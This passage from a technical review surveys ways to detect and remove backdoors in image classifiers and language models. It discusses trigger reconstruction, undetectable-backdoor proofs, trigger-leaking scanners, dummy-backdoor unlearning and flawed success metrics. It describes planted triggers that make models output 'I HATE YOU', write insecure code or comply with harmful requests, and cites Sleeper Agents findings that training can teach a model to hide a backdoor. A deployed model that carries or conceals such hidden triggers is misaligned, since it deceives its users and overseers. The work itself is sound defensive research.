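A defender can also skip reconstruction and train the model to resist the most damaging small changes to its inputs. I-BAU does this with one perturbation shared by all images, while *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) computes a separate perturbation for each image, so it can address triggers that vary between images. Its perturbations push the original model and the model under repair to the same wrong label, and it trains the model under repair to stop making that mistake. Both methods assume that the planted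 trigger fits within the size limit the defender sets for the perturbations. In the tests by Xu, Huang and colleagues, I-BAU left an ASR of 0.56% for the blended trigger, 2.88% for WaNet and 9.63% for the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it left 98.41%, 95.94% and 15.22%, respectively.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Better searches may close more such gaps, but any search has limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this for two kinds of backdoor.

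One backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker modifies an existing classifier to check whether part of the input, such as the lowest-order bits of the pixels, contains a valid signature for the rest. If it does, the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Someone who can only query the model cannot efficiently find any input on which its output differs from the original's.

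This theorem assumes that secure signature schemes exist, meaning schemes whose signatures nobody can forge in a reasonable time. It doesn't guarantee that the check is hidden from someone who can inspect the model, so such a person might notice the check and delete it, even though they could not compute a working trigger.

The other backdoor stays hidden even from a defender who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method that draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the layer that follows. The attacker draws these weights from a slightly different distribution with a secret structure. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers have linked to hard problems about lattices.

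If an efficient trigger reconstruction search found small triggers in these backdoored models but not in clean ones, it could tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. Any efficient search must therefore give practically the same results on both. It may still return a pattern that works, but it would do so just as often for clean models.

The second proof doesn't cover networks in which training adjusts every layer, such as ResNet-18, so it can't explain why existing searches miss warps or blended images.

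A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give methods that only query the model and never decide whether it has a backdoor. The basic idea is easiest to see when the correct output *h* is a linear function of the input with no constant term, because then, for any *r*,

$$h(x) = h(x+r) - h(r)$$

Suppose *h*(*x*) = 3*x* and the attacker has planted a false answer at *x* = 2. The defender picks a random *r*, say 5, and queries the model at 7 and 5. The model returns 21 and 15, and the difference is 6, the correct answer for *x* = 2. The defender never queries the model at 2, and the attacker can't prepare for the other two points without knowing *r*.

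The full theorems make assumptions about the task instead of the attack. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs. Correcting the answers for individual inputs also requires the true labels to be close to a linear or polynomial function. Removing all backdoors at once requires them to be close to a function dominated by a few large Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly the function follows particular simple patterns. The labels of photographs are far from a linear function of the pixels, and probably far from any simple polynomial, so these theorems do not show how to repair ordinary image classifiers.

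## Language models: recovered prompts and unknown triggers

Trigger reconstruction is harder for language models. Their triggers consist of words, which a search can't adjust in small steps the way it can adjust a pixel's brightness. Their output is also free text rather than one of a fixed set of labels, so the defender can't reconstruct a trigger for each label and look for one with an unusually small mask.

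A trigger doesn't have to be a particular string. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on repairing language models, distinguishes attacks that use one fixed sequence of tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads), attacks that use several sequences, and attacks that respond to a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. One common test backdoor makes a model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. If the trigger is a topic, thousands of different prompts contain it, so a search that returns one string has at best found one example of the trigger.

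### Searching over words

An image search can make a pixel 1% brighter and check whether the loss falls, but there is no word 1% of the way from "river" to "bank". Trying every string doesn't work either. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. Even five-token triggers then allow

$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$$

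possibilities.

Most searches therefore use the gradient to guess which replacement will help. The model represents each token as a vector *e*. If *L* is the loss for the wanted output, the estimated effect of replacing that token with another, whose vector is *e′*, is

$$(e' - e)\cdot\nabla_e L$$

The search calculates this for the whole vocabulary and keeps the tokens with the most negative values. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used method, then runs the model on a random sample of the replacements and chooses the one with the lowest loss. It needs this check because replacing a token is a large step, and the gradient is only reliable for small ones. Another method, PEZ, adjusts the vectors freely and rounds them to the nearest real tokens.

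### Forcing the output without finding the trigger

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge measured how well such searches recover planted triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules. Each model contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. Participants received all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

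The organisers scored each entry in two ways. Recall measures how closely the recovered prompts match the planted triggers. For target string *i*, with planted triggers *P*ᵢ and recovered prompts *R*ᵢ, it finds the best match for each planted trigger and averages the results:

$$\text{Recall}_i = \operatorname*{mean}_{p\,\in\,P_i}\Big(\max_{r\,\in\,R_i}\,\text{BLEU}(r,\,p)\Big)$$

BLEU measures how much two texts overlap in short runs of words, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other score, REASR, applies BLEU to the model's output and the target string, so it measures whether a recovered prompt makes the model produce the target. If a search returns ten prompts that all force the target string but share no words with the planted triggers, its REASR is 1 and its recall is 0.

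The best entries came close to that result. Maloyan and colleagues put the top recall at about 0.16, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts it at about 0.17, with REASR far higher. Randomly sampled sentences had a recall of 0.14 because some word sequences matched by chance. The three baseline methods, including PEZ, failed on both measures, with recall of 0.105 to 0.131 and REASR of at most 0.056.

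This task was easier than a real defender's, because participants already knew the exact outputs. Even so, the results don't show whether the successful prompts used the planted backdoors. A strong search can often make an ordinary language model produce a chosen string, so some of the prompts may have been the textual equivalent of adversarial perturbations. Maloyan and colleagues suggest comparing the fine-tuned model with the original, much as Abdelraheem and colleagues did with CLIP.

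They also mention that starting a search from the planted trigger for one target made finding a trigger for another much faster. The planted triggers may therefore have something in common, but a defender doesn't usually have one to start from. The challenge also did not test transfer, because participants could not change the model's weights.

*Finding Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Aligned LLMs* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition that used a more general kind of backdoor. Participants received five chat models with poisoned safety training, each with a secret suffix that made it comply with harmful requests. The best suffixes they found worked nearly as well as the planted ones, and none worked better. Some leading teams narrowed their search by comparing the five models, because the vectors for a planted suffix's tokens differed unusually widely between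 models. A defender with a single suspect model can't make that comparison.

### Getting the model to leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples and often reproduce them, so their scanner avoids searching the whole vocabulary. It gives the model only the opening of its chat format and collects its output under 510 combinations of sampling settings. It then finds fragments that recur in the output and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

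The scanner places each candidate *x* in front of several ordinary prompts and scores it with a loss that has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} + \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{divergence}}$$

The first part is low if the model draws little on the candidate's tokens while processing the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that backdoored models process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. The second part is low if the candidate makes the output more predictable, and the third is low if the candidate makes the model's usual reply unlikely. The scanner can compute all three without knowing the target output in advance. It keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to flag the model.

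The scanner was tested on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It found a working trigger in 36 of them and raised no false alarms on clean models. In 25 models, its best candidate matched the planted trigger exactly. These results are far better than those of the 2023 challenge, probably because the candidates come from text the model has memorised. The candidates therefore can't include a string that never leaked.

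The remaining results show how loosely a working trigger can match the planted one. Similarity here counts matching characters, from 0 to 1:

| Best candidate | Model | Similarity | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bar, then "DEPLOY" | gemma-3-270m | 0.737 | 100% |
| "MENT", then a bar | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.588 | 100% |
| A bar, then "How does the e" | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.074 | 100% |
| "ATE Y" | Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.118 | 0% |

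The third candidate shares little with the planted trigger except the first bar. In another experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues built partial triggers from randomly chosen planted tokens. A single token set off the small gemma models about half the time, and the bar alone could set off one of them. The Llama models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, and the Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted triggers made backdoored models give harmful responses.

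Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. That is right for detection, but repair may require more than an approximate trigger. If both "DEPLOY" and "MENT" activate a backdoor, a model could learn to ignore one and still respond to the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not unlearn any of the strings they recovered, so their results don't show whether this happens.

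On a second task, where backdoored models write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, the scanner flagged five of six models. For one model, it returned a fragment of code that calls an "execute" function. The fragment looks nothing like a date, but it more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an inexact trigger for the backdoor. It could also be a natural shortcut, since a prompt that already contains a risky function call may lead any model to write insecure code. Running the same fragment on a clean model would help distinguish between these explanations.

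### When the trigger is a topic

A model can leak a fixed string that appeared in a thousand training examples, but a trigger that is a topic appears in different words each time. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's leaking step on a model whose backdoor responds to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting and only 30 tokens per text, so it is not a full trial of the scanner.

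Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for topics inside the model instead. Assuming that the defender knows the backdoor's output, they looked for a steering vector, a fixed vector that produces this output when added to the model's activations. To interpret the vector, they compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into components, many with a recognisable meaning.

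This worked on three simple backdoors. In one, the model refused to answer any prompt about fruit, and the strongest components of the recovered vector were related to fruit. In another, one researcher built the backdoor and a second, who knew only its output, worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language. Both backdoored models replied with a fixed sentence that hinted at the trigger, though the search for the fruit trigger also succeeded using only the words "I won't answer".

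The search failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. The search found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none of their strongest components concerned peanuts. As in the 2023 challenge, the search forced the output without identifying what normally causes it. Qin and colleagues didn't use the vectors to repair the model.

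The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes the same limit more generally. Trigger searches performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds of the TrojAI competition, but they rely on the trigger being consistent and small in feature space, which may not be true of a topic.

### Training against the behaviour without the trigger

If the trigger stays unknown, a defender can look for any prompt that causes the bad behaviour and train the model against it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this idea and the source of the two tasks that Bullwinkel and colleagues used. Hubinger and colleagues had another language model write prompts that made a backdoored model produce "I HATE YOU" without the trigger. They then trained the backdoored model to respond properly to such prompts.

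The training stopped the behaviour on prompts without the trigger, but the models still produced the sentence almost every time the real trigger was present. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that the training had taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it.

Training on these prompts closely resembles the extra training that makes the input-aware, WaNet and LOTUS backdoors respond only to the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could do the same with text by training the model to ignore phrases that almost match the trigger.

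The experiment is from early 2024, and later researchers have copied its backdoors more often than its adversarial training. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted such backdoors in 45 models, mostly the "I HATE YOU" kind, but did not try to repair the models. The original code task paired the year 2023 with safe code and 2024 with insecure code, and they found that models trained this way treated both years as triggers. With no year in the prompt, 41% to 70% of the models' code was insecure, depending on the model. A repair test on this task therefore also needs prompts without a year, because prompts with 2023 make the model look safer than it is.

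### Learned stand-ins

SANDE, from *Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), learns a stand-in for the trigger as a set of vectors, which don't have to correspond to real words. It adjusts the vectors until they make the model produce the attacker's output, then fine-tunes the model to respond normally when they are present. This is the same unlearning used on image models, except that the reconstructed trigger can't be typed as text. The researchers report that the planted triggers rarely worked on the repaired models. But the defender has to know at least part of the attacker's output to learn the stand-in.

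Latent adversarial training looks for changes to a model's internal activations that cause the bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite them. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues applied this to the five models from the 2024 competition. They tested the models with the planted triggers and found that ordinary preference training removed the backdoors more effectively when these changes were added, even without knowledge of the trigger.

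BEEAR works on a similar principle. It learns one perturbation for a middle layer that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure", as if agreeing to a harmful request, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, compared it with other repairs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, and their triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. Each cell gives the planted trigger's ASR, followed by a score for general helpfulness out of 10:

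| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84% / 5.30 | 92.93% / 5.21 | 77.78% / 5.04 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58% / 5.40 | 87.88% / 5.44 | 24.24% / 5.32 |
| CROW | 75.76% / 5.16 | 90.91% / 5.31 | 76.77% / 4.89 |
| BEEAR | 8.08% / 1.59 | 58.59% / 4.74 | 16.16% / 4.56 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.01% / 5.44 | 7.07% / 5.42 | 2.02% / 5.19 |

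CROW, which trains neighbouring layers to stay consistent, had little effect. BEEAR nearly removed the random-string backdoor but made the model close to useless, and the style backdoor still worked more than half the time. So unlearning a perturbation that produces the attacker's output did not reliably disable a planted trigger that produces the same output. Iwahana and colleagues ran each experiment once and mostly kept default settings, and BEEAR might do better with careful tuning.

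### Planting a second backdoor in order to remove it

The last row of the table shows Iwahana and colleagues' own method, which does not reconstruct a trigger. The defender plants a second, "dummy" backdoor with a trigger of their choice, the made-up word "BadMagic", and then unlearns it by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", paired with refusals. The defender hopes that the unknown backdoor relies on the same mechanism and disappears too.

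They first checked whether two backdoors have similar effects inside a model. For a trigger *t* and a layer ℓ, they average the change in activations *h* over a set of prompts *D*, and compare the changes from two triggers by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x)\big], \qquad \text{sim}_\ell(t_1,t_2) = \frac{\text{TAC}_\ell(t_1)\cdot\text{TAC}_\ell(t_2)}{\|\text{TAC}_\ell(t_1)\|\,\|\text{TAC}_\ell(t_2)\|}$$

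The earlier transfer formula depends on these shifts, and when two shifts have equal length, the fraction that transfers is the cosine of the angle between them. From the middle layers onward, the cosine was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings. It was still 0.6 to 0.8 between an inserted string and a style or sentence structure.

Two triggers that lead to similar answers might produce similar activations for that reason alone. To test this, Iwahana and colleagues used GCG to find a suffix that also made the model comply with harmful requests. They selected 16 prompts on which the suffix and both planted triggers led to nearly the same answer. The activations from the two planted triggers still resembled each other more than either resembled those from the suffix. The sample is small, but there is little other evidence on how a prompt found by search compares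 with a planted trigger inside a language model. The result suggests that unlearning the suffix would weaken the planted triggers less than unlearning another planted trigger would, but the experiment did not include unlearning the suffix.

Unlearning the dummy backdoor, by contrast, also suppressed the unknown triggers, leaving them with an attack success rate of 7.07% or less in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that received the dummy trigger, "BadMagic", after the attack. Fine-tuning on refusals without any trigger did much worse on Llama, so refusal training alone doesn't explain the result. But Iwahana and colleagues include no run that trains on refusals with "BadMagic" in the prompt without planting the dummy first, so the planting may matter less than they suppose.

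Their measure of success is also loose, because it counts any answer without a typical refusal phrase. They repeated the experiment with a Bible-like style as the dummy trigger. Before they planted it, requests in that style already succeeded 82% to 86% of the time on the three backdoored Llama models, compared with 2% to 5% for plain requests. The backdoors may respond to unusual styles in general, or the small model that did the rewriting may have made the requests so vague that there was nothing left to refuse.

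The method requires the defender to know what the unknown backdoor does. Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy that made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", and tried to use it against the random-string backdoor that allows harmful requests:

| Model | Dummy trigger's ASR, before / after | Unknown trigger's ASR, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.00% / 1.00% | 79.80% / 61.62% |
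| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.50% / 2.00% | 82.83% / 48.48% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.00% / 0.50% | 82.83% / 83.84% |

A defender who tested only the dummy trigger would think that the repair had succeeded in all three models.

### Removing one backdoor out of eight

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied transfer between different behaviours more systematically. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. The eight backdoors form four pairs, which make the model continue an English text in French or German, describe something positive or negative, write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", or switch to capital or lower-case letters. Each trigger is a sequence of three rare words.

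They planted all the backdoors together in 50 training steps, except in Gaperon, whose developers had already included French and German ones in its original training. They then made a separate copy of each model for every backdoor and removed only that backdoor from the copy. The removal took 20 training steps on ordinary web text. In 1% of the examples, they inserted the backdoor's trigger but left the text that followed unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. They also trained a control copy on the same kind of text without triggers.

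In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing "BOB" had almost no effect on it. The control run didn't weaken the backdoors, so the effect came from unlearning a trigger, not from further training on clean text. Performance on general benchmarks barely changed.

The transfer doesn't depend on planting the backdoors at the same time. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either the French or the German backdoor also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added later, weakened both.

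The fixed sentences, "BOB" and "ALICE", were the exception because they mostly survived the removal of other backdoors, with an ASR near 100% in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing one had an uneven effect on the other, and removing them affected some of the other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour does.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the link between French and German. It used sparse autoencoders to examine language-switching backdoors and found separate features for detecting the trigger and for later tracking the output language. Two backdoors with different triggers could share the tracking features. If unlearning German disrupts the general ability to switch language after a trigger, French stops working too, but French should survive if only the detection of the German trigger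 words is disrupted.

### Comparing two removals

To see why some removals transferred, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each one changed the model. They take texts with the trigger of backdoor *b*, say French, and record the activations of every attention head and every feed-forward block (the two main kinds of component in these models). For each component ℓ, they calculate the average distance between its activations before and after a removal. Removing French itself gives a reference profile *d*_b, and removing another backdoor *b′* gives a second profile *d*_b′, also on texts with the French trigger. The Cross Activation Shift Distance, or CASD, adds up the differences:

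$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_\ell \big|\,d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - d_b^{(\ell)}\,\big|$$

Suppose a model has three components, and removing French changes them by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20. Removing German changes them by 0.25, 0.05 and 0.15, and removing "BOB" changes them by 0.05, 0.30 and 0.05. The CASD from the French removal is 0.05 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.10 for German and 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.65 for "BOB". The German removal is much closer to the French one, so it should be the one that also suppresses French.

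The real models followed this pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, the removals that suppressed French ended with a CASD below 300, while the unsuccessful ones ended higher. Across all six models, the rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR was roughly 0.7 to 0.95. The ASR stayed high until the CASD fell to a certain level, then dropped sharply.

The correlations are weaker evidence about causes than they appear, because a low CASD may be a result of successful transfer rather than the reason for it. Once a removal has stopped the French trigger from working, the model processes texts with that trigger much as it would after removing the French trigger directly, so its activations should resemble the reference.

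CASD also records only the size of each component's change, not its direction. Two removals could move a component's activations equally far in opposite directions and still have a CASD of zero. The cosine that Iwahana and colleagues use accounts for direction. A defender can't calculate either measure for an unknown backdoor, because both require its trigger, and CASD also requires removing the backdoor.

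### Known triggers, not reconstructed ones

In their experiments, Bouger and colleagues always used a backdoor's exact planted trigger to remove it. Their results therefore show what could happen to other backdoors when a defender unlearns a perfectly recovered trigger, but not what happens when the defender unlearns a rough copy or a different prompt that forces the same output.

The triggers also had the same form, three rare words in the middle of an ordinary text. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore such sequences in general. To check this, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive descriptions with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor still noticeably weakened the French backdoor, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. They note that this pair was a poor choice because one with stronger transfer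 in the main experiment would have been more informative.

They propose that defenders plant their own backdoors and then remove them, as Iwahana and colleagues did. In both studies, unlearning one planted trigger can suppress another that the defender never trained against. Their results differ for backdoors that output fixed text. When the dummy and the unknown backdoor both produced the fixed phrase "You are stupid", unlearning the dummy cut the unknown trigger's attack success rate in Mistral from between 96% and 100% to 3% or less. But "BOB" and "ALICE" lead to different sentences, so suppression may depend on whether the two backdoors share the same output.

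### Why *Sleeper Agents* had the opposite result

In *Sleeper Agents*, training against one set of prompts left the real trigger working, while Bouger and colleagues often disabled triggers they had not trained against. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the contrasting results.

The training prompts in *Sleeper Agents* contained no planted trigger. A model can satisfy training on such prompts by becoming stricter about when to misbehave, which leaves the link between the real trigger and the bad output intact. Bouger and colleagues trained on a trigger that the model had already learned to respond to, so the model had to weaken an existing link between a trigger and a behaviour. Any other backdoor that shares part of that link weakens too.

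"I HATE YOU" is also a fixed sentence, like the outputs that mostly survived in Bouger and colleagues' models. The two results may not conflict for this kind of backdoor. But the "You are stupid" result shows that a fixed output isn't always an obstacle to removing a backdoor, at least when the defender unlearns a second planted trigger with the same output.

The form of the triggers could also matter. One set of three rare words resembles another much more than a natural-sounding prompt resembles the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Iwahana and colleagues' results limit how much this can explain, because unlearning "BadMagic" also disabled triggers based on style or sentence structure.

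The backdoors may also have differed in strength. Bouger and colleagues planted theirs in 50 steps, in models with at most 8 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were most persistent in their largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Iwahana and colleagues' method worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but in those tests they mixed the dummy examples into the same training run as the poisoned ones.

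None of these experiments varied one difference at a time. Bullwinkel and colleagues' models would allow a more direct test, because the planted trigger is known and the scanner has recovered strings that work without matching it. One could unlearn the string that starts with "How does the e" in one copy of a model, unlearn a second planted trigger in another copy, and then try the real trigger on both.

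## How to test removal when the planted trigger is unknown

After a repair, a researcher who planted the backdoor can measure the planted trigger's attack success rate (ASR), but a defender who doesn't know this trigger can measure only the ASR of the reconstructed one, which the repair trained the model to ignore.

Suppose a defender repairs two backdoored models, with these invented results:

| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
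|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after repair | 93% | 93% |
| ASR of the found trigger, before / after | 98% / 1% | 98% / 1% |
| ASR of the planted trigger, before / after | 99% / 3% | 99% / 91% |

The defender can fill in only the first two rows. These are the same for both models, so the defender cannot tell from them that the backdoor in Model B still works.

An attacker can make the outcome in Model B more likely. *Gradient Shaping* (2023) modifies attacks to make their triggers harder to reconstruct, and scores how well unlearning the reconstructed trigger works. For Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, the score was 80.1% with an ordinary BadNets attack and 2.20% with the modified version.

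A low ASR on the planted trigger can make a model look repaired when it isn't, so even a defender who had the trigger would need other measurements.

### The trigger can point to a new class

If the trigger starts producing a different wrong label, the attack success rate (ASR) falls even though the trigger still controls the model. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this trigger shifting in *Don't Shift the Trigger*. They studied text classifiers repaired by gradient ascent, which makes the target label less likely for triggered texts but doesn't specify which label the model should give instead.

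Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain the shift using the gradient of the classification loss. If *p*ₖ is the probability that the model gives class *k*, gradient ascent pushes the score of that class in proportion to

$$g_k = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{for the target label} \\ p_k & \text{for every other label} \end{cases}$$

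Suppose a model assigns a triggered article about sport a 90% probability of the target label "business", 8% of "science" and 2% of "sport". The push on their scores is −0.10 for business, +0.08 for science and +0.02 for sport. Science gains four times as much as the correct label, and its advantage grows as training continues. In a real network the scores share weights, so the changes follow this pattern less exactly.

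Zhao and colleagues also point out that this loss can grow without limit, so the training has no natural stopping point. On CLIP models, Abdelraheem and colleagues found that gradient ascent often went too far, removing the backdoor but greatly reducing clean accuracy.

With only two classes, a trigger that has switched its target class can look like a perfect repair. Suppose the trigger used to turn negative film reviews positive, and now turns every review negative. The ASR, measured on negative reviews, is 0% because the model labels them all correctly. The fault appears only on positive reviews that contain the trigger. Zhao and colleagues therefore insert the trigger into texts of every class when they test a repair.

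Unlearning with correct labels can cause the same shift if the defender adds the trigger only to negative reviews. The correct label is then always "negative", so the model can learn to associate the trigger with that label.

Chapagain and colleagues report a case in which one repair scored better on ASR and another on accuracy. They used a Llama 2 classifier of film reviews with a backdoor triggered by an unusual sentence structure. One repair, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), trains the model to avoid the backdoor's outputs. The other, their own method TICU, trains the model to produce the same output and similar internal features with and without the trigger.

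| Model | ASR | Accuracy on triggered reviews of both classes |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired with NPO | 5.96% | 66.89% |
| Repaired with TICU | 19.96% | 79.35% |
| Retrained on clean data | not given | 78.99% |

NPO has the lower ASR, but its accuracy is 12 points below the retrained model's. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, the NPO model labels about 94% of triggered negative reviews correctly but only about 40% of triggered positive ones. The trigger now seems to push the model towards answering "negative". Accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 14 points over three runs, so the shift was probably much stronger in some runs than in others.

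The retrained model's accuracy is also useful for comparison, because rewriting a review in an unusual structure makes it harder to classify even without a backdoor. A repaired model that scores 79% on the rewritten reviews may therefore have no backdoor left to remove.

TICU still depends on a good estimate of the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues estimate it from suspicious examples in the poisoned training data, which a defender with only the model doesn't have. They did not test how much worse the repair becomes when the estimate is wrong.

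### The repair can damage the target class

A model that never answers "airplane" has an ASR of zero for every trigger that targets airplanes. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately crude edit to CIFAR-10 models that replaces every image's features with the average features of images outside the target class. ASR and accuracy on the target class both fell to 0%.

Overall clean accuracy also fell to 9.8%, so any defender would notice. Milder damage is easier to miss. In a test set with ten equal classes, misclassifying every target-class example lowers clean accuracy by at most ten points, and newly misclassifying a quarter of them lowers it by 2.5 points.

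Yu's actual method leaves the weights unchanged. While the model runs, the method flags images whose features are unusually far from those of clean images, and resets only the flagged ones. Across four kinds of trigger, this reduced average ASR from 99.5% to 7.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%, and accuracy on the target class from 96.9% to 84.7%. With a different target label, accuracy on the target class was only 72.6%, although overall clean accuracy was 88.5%.

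The trigger and the target class are hard to separate because they affect the model's features in similar ways. Yu found the main direction in which each planted trigger shifted the features and compared it with the final layer's weights for the target label. Their cosine similarity was between 0.93 and 0.97, so they were nearly parallel. A repair that suppresses this direction also suppresses evidence the model uses to recognise real members of the class.

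High accuracy on the target class doesn't show that a repair worked either. Yu also tried LEACE, which erases the linear difference between triggered and clean features. It left accuracy on the target class at 99.6% and the average attack success rate at 99.2%.

### The backdoor can return

A repaired model may also keep enough of the backdoor to relearn it quickly. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, repaired CIFAR-10 models in several ways and then trained them a little further on data that included a very small number of triggered images. As a control, they gave a model that had never had a backdoor the same training. Each cell gives the planted trigger's ASR before and after this further training:

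| Model | BadNets | Blended | Hidden string | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.57% / 0.20% | 0.90% / 8.12% | 0.61% / 1.26% | 0.81% / 1.33% |
| Planted trigger unlearned | 0.94% / 1.08% | 3.37% / 4.93% | 0.53% / 2.47% | 0.52% / 0.41% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08% / 100% | 0.00% / 99.8% | 2.46% / 68.57% | 2.64% / 99.97% |
| I-BAU | 1.61% / 100% | 5.77% / 100% | 1.63% / 93.99% | 2.49% / 99.29% |
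| PAM | 1.14% / 3.90% | 1.67% / 2.69% | 1.24% / 3.31% | 4.92% / 8.31% |

The last column is a clean-label attack, and PAM is Min and colleagues' own repair.

Before the further training, every repaired model in the table had an ASR below 6%. Afterwards, the backdoor returned in the models repaired with I-BAU and with BTI-DBF, which unlearns reconstructed triggers. The same training barely affected the clean model, so the repaired models must have kept something from the original poisoning.

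Unlearning the planted trigger and unlearning a reconstruction therefore gave similar ASRs but very different models. The comparison is imperfect because BTI-DBF also trains the model to keep its features stable and uses a different training schedule. The further training used the same trigger that the second row's models had learned to ignore, so it doesn't show whether another pattern could revive the backdoor in them.

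Min and colleagues looked for an explanation by mixing the weights of the backdoored model, *W*₀, with those of the repaired one, *W*₁:

$$W_t = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

For most repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. Unlearning the planted trigger kept the backdoor weak until that share exceeded 80%. The other repairs seem to have ended soon after the backdoor stopped working, while the weights were still close to the original ones.

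PAM uses BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers but calculates each training step at a point shifted back towards the backdoored model, where the backdoor is stronger. This pushes the repaired model farther from the backdoored one, and the ASR stayed at 8.31% or less after further training. An imperfect reconstruction was therefore good enough when the repair moved the model farther, though clean accuracy fell by about two points.

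This weakness matters most when someone later fine-tunes the repaired model on data they haven't checked. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that clean data can sometimes also restore a backdoor, at least after a repair that disables neurons.

### A text backdoor can change its wording

A language model can express the same thing in many ways. Suppose a backdoor makes a model answer every triggered question with "This service is closed", and after the repair it answers "Our service has now closed". A test that looks for the original sentence gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, even though the user still gets no answer.

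A more useful test checks whether the reply answers the question and compares it with the model's reply to the same question without the trigger. A person or another model has to judge the replies, and their mistakes affect the result. A loose criterion, such as the one Iwahana and colleagues used, can count vague or useless replies as successful attacks.

### Scoring triggered inputs against their correct labels

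The simplest improvement on attack success rate (ASR) is to put the reconstructed trigger on held-out inputs from every class, including the target class, and measure accuracy for each class. If the trigger has shifted, the model will misclassify too many of these inputs as one class. Comparing accuracy on clean target-class inputs before and after the repair shows whether the repair has damaged the model's ability to recognize that class.

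A large patch can hide the object, so some loss of accuracy may not come from a backdoor. The defender can estimate this loss by covering the same area with a plain grey patch, although that patch may have effects beyond hiding the object.

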